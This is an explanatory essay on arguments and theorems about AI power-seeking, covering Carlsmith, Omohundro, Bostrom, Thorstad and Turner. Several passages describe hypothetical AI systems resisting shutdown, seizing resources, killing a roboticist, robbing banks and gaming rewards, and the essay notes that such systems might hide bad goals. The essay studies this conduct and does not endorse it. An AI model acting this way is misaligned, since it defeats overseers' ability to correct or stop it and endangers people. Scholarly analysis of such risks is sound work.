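# From deductive arguments to multiplied probabilities in the case for AI risk

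## What is the difference between deriving AI power-seeking and estimating its probability?

Much of the concern about advanced artificial intelligence is about power-seeking, meaning active efforts by an AI system to gain or keep influence or resources in ways its designers did not intend. In older arguments, power-seeking almost follows from the fact that a system has a goal and plans well for it. In newer ones, power-seeking is one of a series of events that would have to occur before a catastrophe, and the author estimates the probability of each event and multiplies them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) did this with six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%.

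### Goals, means and catastrophe

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for nearly everybody who does it. One person wants to raise a family and another wants to paint, and neither cares about the form, but failing to file would cause trouble that interferes with both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this example in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) to point out that many people can share an instrumental goal without feeling any urge towards it.

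Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means are useful for so many different goals that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow lists self-preservation, keeping one's present desires, self-improvement and acquiring resources as the usual candidates. An AI system whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi would have a use for more computers and a reason to keep running, though nobody gave it either aim. Bostrom argues that certain means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Much of the later dispute is about that inference.

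An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential, a definition Carlsmith adapts from the philosopher Toby Ord. This includes extinction, but also a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI systems, if that future is worth only a small part of what they could otherwise have reached. Power-seeking matters because it makes harm harder to contain. Carlsmith observes that the damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist the cleanup, as a strategically capable system that seeks power would resist efforts to contain it.

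### Valid arguments and default claims

To derive a conclusion is to show that it follows from some premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. The entry gives an example: all toasters are gold, and all gold things are time-travel devices, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but unsound, because its premises are false. An invalid or unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so a flaw in a derivation of power-seeking does not show that AI systems will not seek power.

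If every capable planner pursues whatever would help it reach its goal, and power would help any planner reach its goal, then every capable planner pursues power. This argument is valid, but its premises are too strong. For example, a system whose goal is to switch itself off has no reason to protect itself. Defenders of the general idea concede such cases, so they write "almost any goal" instead of "any goal" and "by default" instead of "always". Both changes affect what conclusion follows from the premises.

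A claim about almost all possible goals may not hold for the AI systems that companies will actually build. In the same way, all penguins are birds and almost all birds can fly, but it does not follow that almost all penguins can fly. Companies select goals rather than drawing them at random from all possible ones, so the argument needs a further premise that their selection does not favour the exceptions.

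A default claim describes what happens unless something intervenes. For example, milk left standing goes sour, and keeping milk fresh in a refrigerator doesn't disprove this. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) made a default claim in *The Basic AI Drives*, where he defined "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A case where nobody counteracted the tendency and it still failed to appear would refute such a claim. But the claim loses its content if its defender can look at each such case afterwards and decide that something must have counteracted the tendency. A default claim also doesn't settle how often people will intervene or how difficult they will find it. The claim about milk remains true even in a town where every household owns a refrigerator and very little milk goes sour.

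The strongest claims in the AI literature, which can be called "near-entailments," combine both qualifications. Their defenders say these claims follow from goal-directed planning alone, apart from exceptions that a designer would have to build in.

### Credences and the chain rule

An estimate starts from degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a speaker who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will still be alive for his next conference presentation, and is less confident that the presentation will go well. Philosophers call these degrees of belief credences and express them as probabilities, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. A credence of 65% describes how strongly someone believes a claim, not necessarily how often something has happened.

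A conditional credence is the credence a person should have in a claim on the supposition that certain other claims are true. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* has the standard definition, which in the notation used here reads:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The chain rule follows from it. For three claims the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

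The equation holds because replacing each conditional probability on the right with its definition gives P(A) × P(A and B)/P(A) × P(A and B and C)/P(A and B). Everything cancels except P(A and B and C), which is the left side. The derivation requires only that the probabilities in the denominators are above zero, so the three claims may depend on each other to any degree.

Suppose a bill becomes law only if a committee approves it, the legislature passes it and the president then signs it. An observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the committee will approve the bill. If it does, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the legislature will pass it, and if the legislature passes it too, a 90% chance that the president will sign it. She should therefore put the chance that the bill becomes law at 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 36%.

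Dropping the conditions is an easy mistake. Before the committee meets, the observer's plain credence that the legislature will pass the bill is only 40%, because the bill cannot reach the floor without the committee's approval. Her plain credence that the president will sign it is 36%. If she multiplies 50%, 40% and 36%, she gets about 7%, a fifth of the correct 36%, because she has counted her doubts about the committee three times and her doubts about the legislature twice.

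An estimate also contains a derivation, because multiplying the probabilities is valid reasoning. Anyone who holds the observer's three credences but denies the 36% is being inconsistent. The uncertainty lies in the three credences, which a critic can see and propose alternatives to.

### When all must happen and when any is enough

The bill needs all three approvals. Conjunctive decomposition means estimating the probability of such an outcome by splitting it into premises that must all hold and multiplying their conditional credences. Other outcomes need only one of several things to happen. For example, a house might have three old heaters, each with an independent 20% chance of starting a fire over the next ten years. The chance that none starts a fire is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the chance of at least one fire is about 49%. If a fire instead required all three heaters to fail, each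 with the same 20% chance, its probability would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or under 1%.

In a disjunctive argument, any one of several routes is enough to produce the outcome. Adding a route can raise the total probability but never lower it, and adding a requirement to a conjunctive argument does the reverse. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether an author describes the problem as a list of routes or a list of requirements, and the choice is not always obvious. Carlsmith's six premises form a conjunction, but one of them concerns what "some" deployed systems will do, so each deployed system is another chance for that premise to be true. He also regards his product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe of the same type could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive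 to do so.

### What would count against each claim

A deductive argument might have the conclusion "a capable planner with almost any goal will seek power", whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise, loosely paraphrased, is a probability estimate: "I give 65% to some deployed systems seeking power in harmful ways, given three earlier premises". Those premises are, roughly, that AI systems able to plan strategically and act powerfully become feasible by 2070, that people have strong incentives to build them, and that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. By "harmful" he means causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total.

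The sentence about capable planners specifies no date and no threshold of damage. It includes the word "almost", so a single odd goal does not refute it. A large and ordinary class of goals for which power is useless or not worth pursuing would count against it, as would a large class of capable planners that would gain from power and do not pursue it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues for the second possibility in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This is an objection to the inference in Bostrom's formulation, because an agent with several goals will not necessarily pursue something that is useful for one of them. Thorstad adds that even an agent that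 does pursue it may stop far short of catastrophe, since most people want a salary but very few want permanent control over humanity.

A defender of the general claim can answer that scruples like Thorstad's are exceptions that a designer would have to build in. That seems fair, but the argument then depends on how hard such scruples are to build in, or how readily they come with ordinary training, and nobody can settle that by thinking about planning in general.

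The 65% estimate depends on different evidence from the general claim. A person could believe that most capable planners would be harmless, and so reject the general claim, but still hold the 65% because a few reckless deployments would do enough damage. Accepting the general claim doesn't require raising the estimate to 100% either. Carlsmith explains the remaining 35% by the chance that people will have learned from smaller failures first, by possible limits on the systems' abilities and on how far ahead their goals extend, and by the strong incentives that companies and governments have to avoid mistakes on the scale of trillions of dollars. Evidence about any of these should change the estimate. Evidence that developers reliably catch such systems before release, even where unsafe ones are tempting and safe ones are hard to build, would lower it.

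The 65% is conditional on all three earlier premises being true. If one turns out false, say because nobody manages to build such systems by 2070, the overall probability falls to zero, but the 65% is not refuted. Nor is it refuted if all three hold and no great damage follows, since the estimate implies a 35% chance of that outcome. The same outcome would be stronger evidence against an estimate of 99%. With a long forecasting record, one can check whether events given a 65% probability happened about 65% of the time. There is no such record for this event, so most criticism of the number has to be criticism of the reasons behind it.

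### The main works in order

Omohundro posted his paper online in November 2007, but most authors date it to 2008 because it appeared in a conference volume that February. In March 2008 he presented the argument in a ten-minute talk at a workshop in Memphis. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took great care. He thought the reasoning was almost self-evident, and later remarked in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it.

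In 2012, Bostrom named the idea instrumental convergence and stated it more cautiously. In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, he went on to conclude that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" (as quoted by Gallow) of creating machine superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human thinking in virtually every field.

Other researchers then tried to replace the informal reasoning with proofs. Thorstad dates the first of these power-seeking theorems to 2015, in work by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, and traces most of the later ones to a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Carlsmith's report is from April 2021, so the two approaches overlapped. He also kept the older idea that suitably intelligent and strategic planners will by default have incentives to gain power, and he assumes it as background to the premises he assigns probabilities to. In May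 2022 he added a note to the report raising his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

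## Did Omohundro and Bostrom derive power-seeking?

Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that capable AI systems will tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown, which is power-seeking if the designers did not intend it. But neither set out to show that AI systems will seek power as such. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that power has little explicit role in Omohundro's 2008 paper or Bostrom's 2012 paper, and that later researchers added it to the list of convergent goals.

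### Omohundro's argument step by step

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. His argument concerns what such a system would do once it became powerful enough to change its own software and hardware. The argument is meant to apply whatever the goal is, and whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

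The system would first have reason to improve itself. A chess program that finds a faster search algorithm plays better in every later game, so a single effort brings a lasting benefit. The argument holds only when that benefit outweighs the effort and risk of making the change. Omohundro recognized that a careless change could also alter the system's goals, and he expected systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. He thought attempts to prevent self-improvement would fail. If programmers locked the system out of its own code, it would treat the lock as a problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to editing its code, it could build a second program to do the work.

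A system that will keep modifying itself has to know what the modifications are for, so Omohundro next argues that it would make its goals explicit. Real situations involve trade-offs, such as how a robot that plays both chess and checkers should divide its time. Economists represent trade-offs with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable the agent finds it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

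EU(action) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome given action) × U(outcome)

Only this step uses a theorem, the expected utility theorem. In Omohundro's version, an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or else it can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. His example is a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will travel in circles, spending time and energy on each trip without improving her situation.

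An agent with such preferences won't necessarily correct them. Omohundro argues that competitors push agents to become more rational by looking for irrational behaviour and profiting from it, but this only corrects irrationality that somebody is currently exploiting. A self-improving AI could go further by searching for every possible weakness in itself, and he expects it to remove them all if that doesn't take too many resources.

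He then argues that the system would protect its utility function. If an arsonist gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, the agent would destroy what it now values, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This is another argument based on what the system would lose, and Omohundro himself lists three exceptions. A system might have an unusual utility function that rewards it for changing that function. It might delete part of the function to save storage. Or it might add a desire for revenge and show this to an opponent as a deterrent, a case he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman.

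The argument for self-preservation and resource acquisition rests largely on an example. A chess robot wins no games while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It would also benefit from more computers and money. A later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013), added the premise that the example needs, which is that the robot's utility function gives murder no negative weight. The robot will therefore kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. It will also break into computers and rob banks.

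An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that premise. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 games. If disabling the switch is certain to work and takes the time of ten games, it has an expected utility of 990, so the robot disables the switch. Now suppose the designers add a penalty of 600 games for disabling the switch to the robot's utility function. The expected utility of disabling it falls to 390, so the robot leaves the switch alone. With a penalty of 400 games, the figure would be 590, and the robot would still disable the switch.

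Omohundro proposes this kind of remedy. He wants designers to include "prosocial terms" in the utility function, along with laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths. The remedy fits the rest of his argument better than it may seem to. A system with an aversion to one particular act still has a reason to reach the same result another way. But a system that values people's welfare for its own sake would have the same reason to protect that value as the chess robot has to protect its interest in chess.

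### From the rationality theorem to actual AI systems

In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong separated a weak version of Omohundro's thesis from a strong one. The weak version is that an AI of a generic design could end up with these drives. Armstrong thinks Omohundro comes close to establishing this, because each step makes the system better at achieving its original goal and so is consistent with its original programming. The strong version, that such an AI would very likely end up with the drives, requires further assumptions, several of which concern the expected utility theorem.

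An agent that can be exploited in theory may lose very little in practice. Armstrong observes that people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but don't usually lose money to the same trick again and again. An AI that was equally good at limiting its losses would be under little pressure to become fully rational. Similarly, Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs and may save effort by leaving them alone.

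Becoming rational also has drawbacks. Omohundro acknowledged that calculating the expected utility of every action takes more computation than any real system has, so a system could get only part of the benefit. Armstrong argues that an expected utility maximiser will also sacrifice anything outside its utility function for the smallest gain within it. A system that doesn't yet have a utility function, and doesn't fully understand its own values, might reasonably hesitate to write one down in case it permanently leaves out something important. Armstrong adds that a group of agents might all agree to forgo this kind of rationality to maintain cohesion.

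Even agents that are already rational might choose to give up their rationality. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) noticed that two rational AIs might be unwilling to merge into a rational AI but willing to merge into an irrational one. For example, two equally strong AIs that need the same machine might agree to merge into one that flips a coin to decide whose project gets it. The merged AI prefers the coin flip to giving either project the machine outright. No expected utility maximiser can have that preference, because the expected utility of the coin flip is the average of the utilities of the two outcomes and cannot be higher than both.

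Even if every advanced AI does maximise expected utility, that alone does not show that they would be dangerous. Armstrong points out that any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function, if the function is complicated enough. One therefore cannot predict what a maximiser will do without knowing roughly what its utility function contains. To conclude that advanced AIs would be dangerous, Omohundro has to assume that realistic ones will have fairly simple utility functions, which leave out most of what people care about. Armstrong thinks this assumption is plausible but that Omohundro has not shown it to be true.

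Armstrong also used people as a test case. Omohundro had cited the $8 billion that people spend each year on self-improvement as a sign of how general the drive is. Armstrong replied that people who avoid improving their reasoning, or who turn down high-powered careers, should count as evidence against this. One reader objected that a person who gives up some rationality for pleasure is trading a means for an end, just as people who spend their savings on a trip to Tahiti don't show that money is useless. This objection works well if the thesis is only that rationality and money are useful, but less well if it is that agents will keep accumulating them, because people often stop.

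Omohundro's argument therefore comes very close to an entailment for an agent that already maximises expected utility, has a goal that more time and resources would help it achieve, and values nothing else that would count against taking them. But in the abstract of his 2008 paper, he makes the broader claim that the drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", though he also limits the claim about protecting utility functions to "almost all systems" and discusses exceptions. He qualifies the general claim with "unless explicitly counteracted", which makes it a claim about what happens by default, not an entailment.

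Armstrong suggests reading the argument more modestly, as a simplified model like supply and demand curves in economics. Few people behave exactly as the curves predict, but an economist can still ask how and why a particular market departs from them. Similarly, someone who claims that an AI design is safe would have to explain how it differs from the chess robot. This seems the most useful reading, though it means giving up the claim to have shown what AI systems will do.

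### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's paper does not depend on the expected utility theorem. He argues for two separate theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system that is extremely intelligent in this sense could care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

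Bostrom gives several replies to the objection that a system intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to see that it shouldn't. On David Hume's theory of motivation, beliefs alone never motivate action, so a system could know every moral truth and not care. If Hume was wrong, a strong enough desire might still override what the system believes. And if full rationality does require certain values, a system could lack them and still be very good at planning. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

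The thesis has small exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. It also does not show which goals developers are likely to produce. Bostrom does say that a system that only calculates digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare, but this engineering judgment does not follow from the thesis.

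The instrumental convergence thesis then lets us predict something about a system without knowing its final goals. Bostrom states the thesis at three different strengths in one paper. In the paper's abstract, he writes that agents with any of a wide range of final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". When he introduces the thesis, he describes some instrumental goals as likely aims for "almost any intelligent agent". In the formal statement, he writes that convergent values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The formal version is the weakest, since "many" could be a small fraction of all possible agents.

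Bostrom supports the thesis by going through five instrumental values, and he gives reasons why each might fail to apply.

| Instrumental value | Why it would help | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards a future goal | Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy |
| Keeping its final goals | An agent with the same goals will go on promoting them | The agent may gain by changing its goals, for instance to win the trust of others |
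| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Good advice may be available, or the improvement may cost too much |
| Better technology | The agent can get more of what it values from the same inputs | Developing or learning to use the technology may cost more than it is worth |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computers are useful for almost any physical project | The agent may lack cheap ways to acquire or use them, or face equally powerful rivals |

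Each of these rows rests on an argument about what an agent would gain and give up, usually with an example, rather than on a theorem. The strongest case concerns what Bostrom calls a singleton, here a superintelligence with no serious rivals or opposition. Even a singleton that only wants to make 32 paperclips could find a use for unlimited resources. After making the paperclips, it could keep checking that there really are 32, and build more equipment for further checks. Each check helps less than the one before, but a tiny gain is enough reason to continue if the agent gives up nothing to get the resources and has nothing better to do.

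That example also shows that the result depends heavily on there being no downsides and no rivals. Bostrom says that competition between powerful agents complicates convergent reasons in ways nobody fully understands. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argued that AIs that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of doing so, would also have less motive to fight. Suppose an AI could get 40% of what it wants by cooperating, all of it by winning a conflict, and nothing by losing one. It does better by fighting only if its chance of winning is above 40%. An AI with a 30% chance would therefore cooperate, so the danger is lower than its chance of winning alone would suggest.

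Bostrom's warning about the calculator of pi has the same conditional form. He writes that if it comes to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour will "instantly take a sinister turn". This is nearly true by definition for an agent that values only digits. Bostrom still has to show that such an agent will exist and that destroying humanity will be its best option. His general thesis is thus further from an entailment than Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, but it applies to many more systems. To conclude, as *Superintelligence* does, that catastrophe is the default outcome, he also needs claims about how powerful the first superintelligence will be and what goals it will have.

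### Readers who dropped the qualifications

Some later accounts make stronger claims than Omohundro and Bostrom did. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) write that Omohundro argued that goal preservation is a fundamental drive of "any intelligent system", although he had listed three exceptions. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, changes Bostrom's "many intelligent agents" to "any AI agents". *Institutional AI* (2026) describes convergent goals as appearing "regardless of final objectives", but its next sentence includes Omohundro's qualification that something might explicitly counteract them.

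An article in Scientific American makes the strongest claim, calling a machine's wish to preserve its own existence "a logical consequence" of the fact that it cannot achieve its purpose if it is dead. It concludes that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch. But that fact implies only that a robot that has been switched off will not fetch the coffee. The wish follows only if the robot also plans around threats to its own operation, and whether it acts on the wish depends on what else it values.

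*The Veto Variable* (2026) also attributes convergent goals to capable agents "whatever their terminal goal", but it identifies more carefully what can be proved. If achieving a goal requires a system to operate for some period, it follows logically that shutting the system down early makes the goal less likely to be achieved. The paper concedes that this gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, and so does not predict behaviour. For example, the chess robot would lose the same number of games by being unplugged whether the penalty for disabling its switch is 400 games or 600, but it disables the switch at 400 and accepts the risk of being unplugged at 600.

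### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. The weakest, Goal Realization, is that several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity and amount to an existential catastrophe.

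Bostrom's formal statement says that certain instrumental goals would be useful to a wide range of agents (Goal Realization) and infers that many agents are likely to pursue them (Goal Pursuit). Thorstad finds that several later authors define instrumental convergence as usefulness alone, then assume or argue that pursuit follows. It may not follow, because an agent weighs all its goals together. Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank, which would get him money but which he would not do.

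Omohundro's chess robot robs banks because it values only chess, so nothing counts against the robbery except the risk of failure. Thorstad has other values that keep him from robbing banks. Omohundro and Thorstad can agree about both cases and still disagree about which one future AI systems will resemble. Goal Pursuit therefore needs evidence about all the values that AI systems will have. It also needs some reason to think that these systems will pursue goals in the way the theory assumes, which Thorstad mentions as a separate problem and sets aside.

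Inferring Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires a claim about degree, since an agent that wants some power may not want control over everyone. Thorstad considers an argument for this claim based on misalignment, which means that a system has goals that are undesirable from a human point of view. The argument is that people will soon deploy many misaligned systems, and that these systems would be likely to seek power to a catastrophic degree.

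He objects that the two premises need different kinds of misalignment. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, and it would not be surprising if many systems had flaws that small. But such flaws would not make a system seek to disempower humanity. For that, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that the amount it could achieve would outweigh the harm. The chess robot with a penalty of 400 games has the second problem on a small scale, because it values the extra games more than it disvalues disabling the switch.

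Defenders of the argument point to training that went wrong. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but notes that many of them involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires. He adds that language models understand much better what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

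This is good evidence against the idea that an advanced AI would misunderstand its instructions so badly. It is much weaker evidence about what such a system would do, because under the orthogonality thesis a system can know the right answer without caring about it. Thorstad himself notes that a system with bad goals might have an incentive to hide them. His objection doesn't show that training will give AI systems scruples like his, but it doesn't have to, because the burden of proof is on those who claim that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power. He thinks a growing number of researchers have looked for mathematical proofs because informal arguments have not met this burden.

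## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

The theorems prove that certain idealised planners would take resources or avoid shutdown. Each result follows from the assumptions of a mathematical model. The dispute is over how much we can infer from these models about AI systems that people might build.

### A planner that takes resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to express Omohundro's argument mathematically. They divide a universe into a finite number of regions. At each step, an agent allocates resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region, and it always follows the best strategy available.

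Suppose nothing that happens in one region affects an agent's utility, and the agent can extract resources there by a method that eventually returns the resources it uses, as a solar panel returns the energy that went into making it. If the extracted resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy includes extracting resources from that region. Another theorem shows that an agent that does care about the region, but by less than it stands to gain elsewhere, also extracts resources, just as the chess robot disables its switch when the penalty is too small.

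Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is more useful for answering particular objections. In the model, an agent that can use resources both on Earth and elsewhere in space will use both, unless taking Earth's resources would use up more than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely, since sunlight alone delivers about 10 million joules a day to each square metre of land. Their result answers the objection that a powerful AI would leave humanity alone because there is so much energy elsewhere in space. The model also answers the objection that powerful systems would prefer to trade, because its agent trades with people only while trade brings in more than force would.

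The agent in this model harms people because it places too little value on the region where they live. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) accepts that such a premise, if true, might lead to a catastrophic conclusion. But the premise is about how an agent would weigh human welfare against other things, and he doesn't think instrumental convergence gives us a reason to believe it.

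### Power as average achievable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which Turner, Smith and colleagues posted in 2019 and published in 2021, tries to prove a single result about most goals. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards. A finite Markov decision process has finite sets of states and actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

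Let V*(s) be the most discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and plans perfectly. This depends on the reward function R. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by averaging over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the reward for its current state no matter what it does next. The factor at the front converts a total over an endless future into an amount per step.

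For example, suppose a robot in a corridor can enter a kitchen, a hall or a dock. If it enters the dock, it shuts down permanently. If it enters the kitchen or the hall, it can stay there or move between the two, but it can never return to the corridor. Each place has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The dock's power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. The kitchen and the hall each have a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, because the robot can settle in whichever has the higher reward. Adding a third connected room would raise the power of each room to 3/4.

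An action seeks power, in this sense, if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does. This definition doesn't guarantee that optimal agents seek power. In one environment in the paper's appendix, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going northeast to one with power 2/3. But if rewards are random, going northeast is twice as likely to be optimal, because the more powerful state is usually a detour.

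### What "most reward functions" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so Turner and colleagues compare each one with its permutations, which assign the same numbers to the states in a different arrangement. Suppose the rewards for the dock, kitchen and hall are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The corridor's reward doesn't affect the choice, because the robot is about to leave it for good. There are six arrangements:

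| Dock | Kitchen | Hall | Where an optimal robot settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dock |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dock |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Kitchen |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Kitchen |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Hall |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Hall |

The robot shuts down in two cases and avoids shutdown in four. Any three different numbers would give the same count. With three rooms there are 24 arrangements, and the robot avoids shutdown in 18 of them.

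The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes the dock the best choice, exchanging the dock's reward with the kitchen's makes the kitchen the best choice. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour avoiding the dock as favour entering it. The definition of "most" requires only this, so it allows a tie. Turner and colleagues also prove that when one action leaves strictly more useful options open, the count is not a tie for at least one reward function.

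They apply this method to any choice where the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, meaning the same pattern of possible futures with the states relabelled. If the agent can't reach those futures in some other way, the action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal at every discount rate. Few realistic environments have such exact symmetries, so Turner and colleagues also prove a result for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. If such an agent has several states where it could remain forever, it tends not to end up in any particular one. A shutdown state is one of these, and an agent that enters it can never leave, so the agent tends never to enter it.

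In their example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost is just to the left of the player. Going left ends the game, while going right leaves thousands of other long-run patterns of play possible. Most reward functions therefore favour going right, although very few resemble the game's scoring system.

The theorem counts possible reward functions and does not give the probability that an AI system will have one of them. To turn four out of six into a probability, we must also assume that all six arrangements are equally likely. If designers who want the robot to shut down always give the dock the highest reward, the robot will shut down every time, and the table will still be correct. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be difficult to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They conjecture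 that patient agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they state that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

### From perfect planners to trained systems

Real AI systems rarely find optimal policies, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the counting argument does not require them. Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that turns settings, such as a reward function, into a decision. The procedure is retargetable if rearranging its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose every setting that leads to shutdown has n rearrangements that lead to survival, and no two of these are the same. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to shutdown. In the robot example, n is 2, which gives the ratio of four to two.

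The theorem covers a wide range of procedures, including one that ignores its settings and picks an outcome at random. Such a procedure has no goals and gains nothing by surviving. It usually survives, but only because most of the available outcomes involve survival. The theorem can therefore apply to a system that does not want power in any ordinary sense.

The prediction also depends on which rewards one rearranges. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player begins with five possible actions. Suppose that all of them except climbing down a ladder lead to death. Most arrangements of rewards for the actions themselves favour one of the four fatal actions, but most arrangements of rewards for what happens later favour the ladder, because a living player can reach more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli point out this difference and argue that systems whose final outcomes can be retargeted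 are both more useful and more worrying. That seems right, but it means that one has to know something about what a system's goals concern before one can predict anything from the count.

Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable. DQN, an early algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward can send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms could find a sword as well as the key in the first room. If it stays for the key because the key has a higher reward, swapping the two rewards will send it after the sword. They infer that more capable training methods will have stronger tendencies of this kind. They also suggest that advanced training will, for most reward functions, produce systems that seek power in the real world, but they describe this as speculation.

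One difficulty is that a system may not adopt its training reward as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli note that rewards change a neural network during training but don't ensure that it will try to maximise reward in new situations. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner likewise predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

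Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address this difficulty by considering every goal that fits the agent's behaviour in training. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin at the end of each level. In training, the agent's behaviour fitted two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

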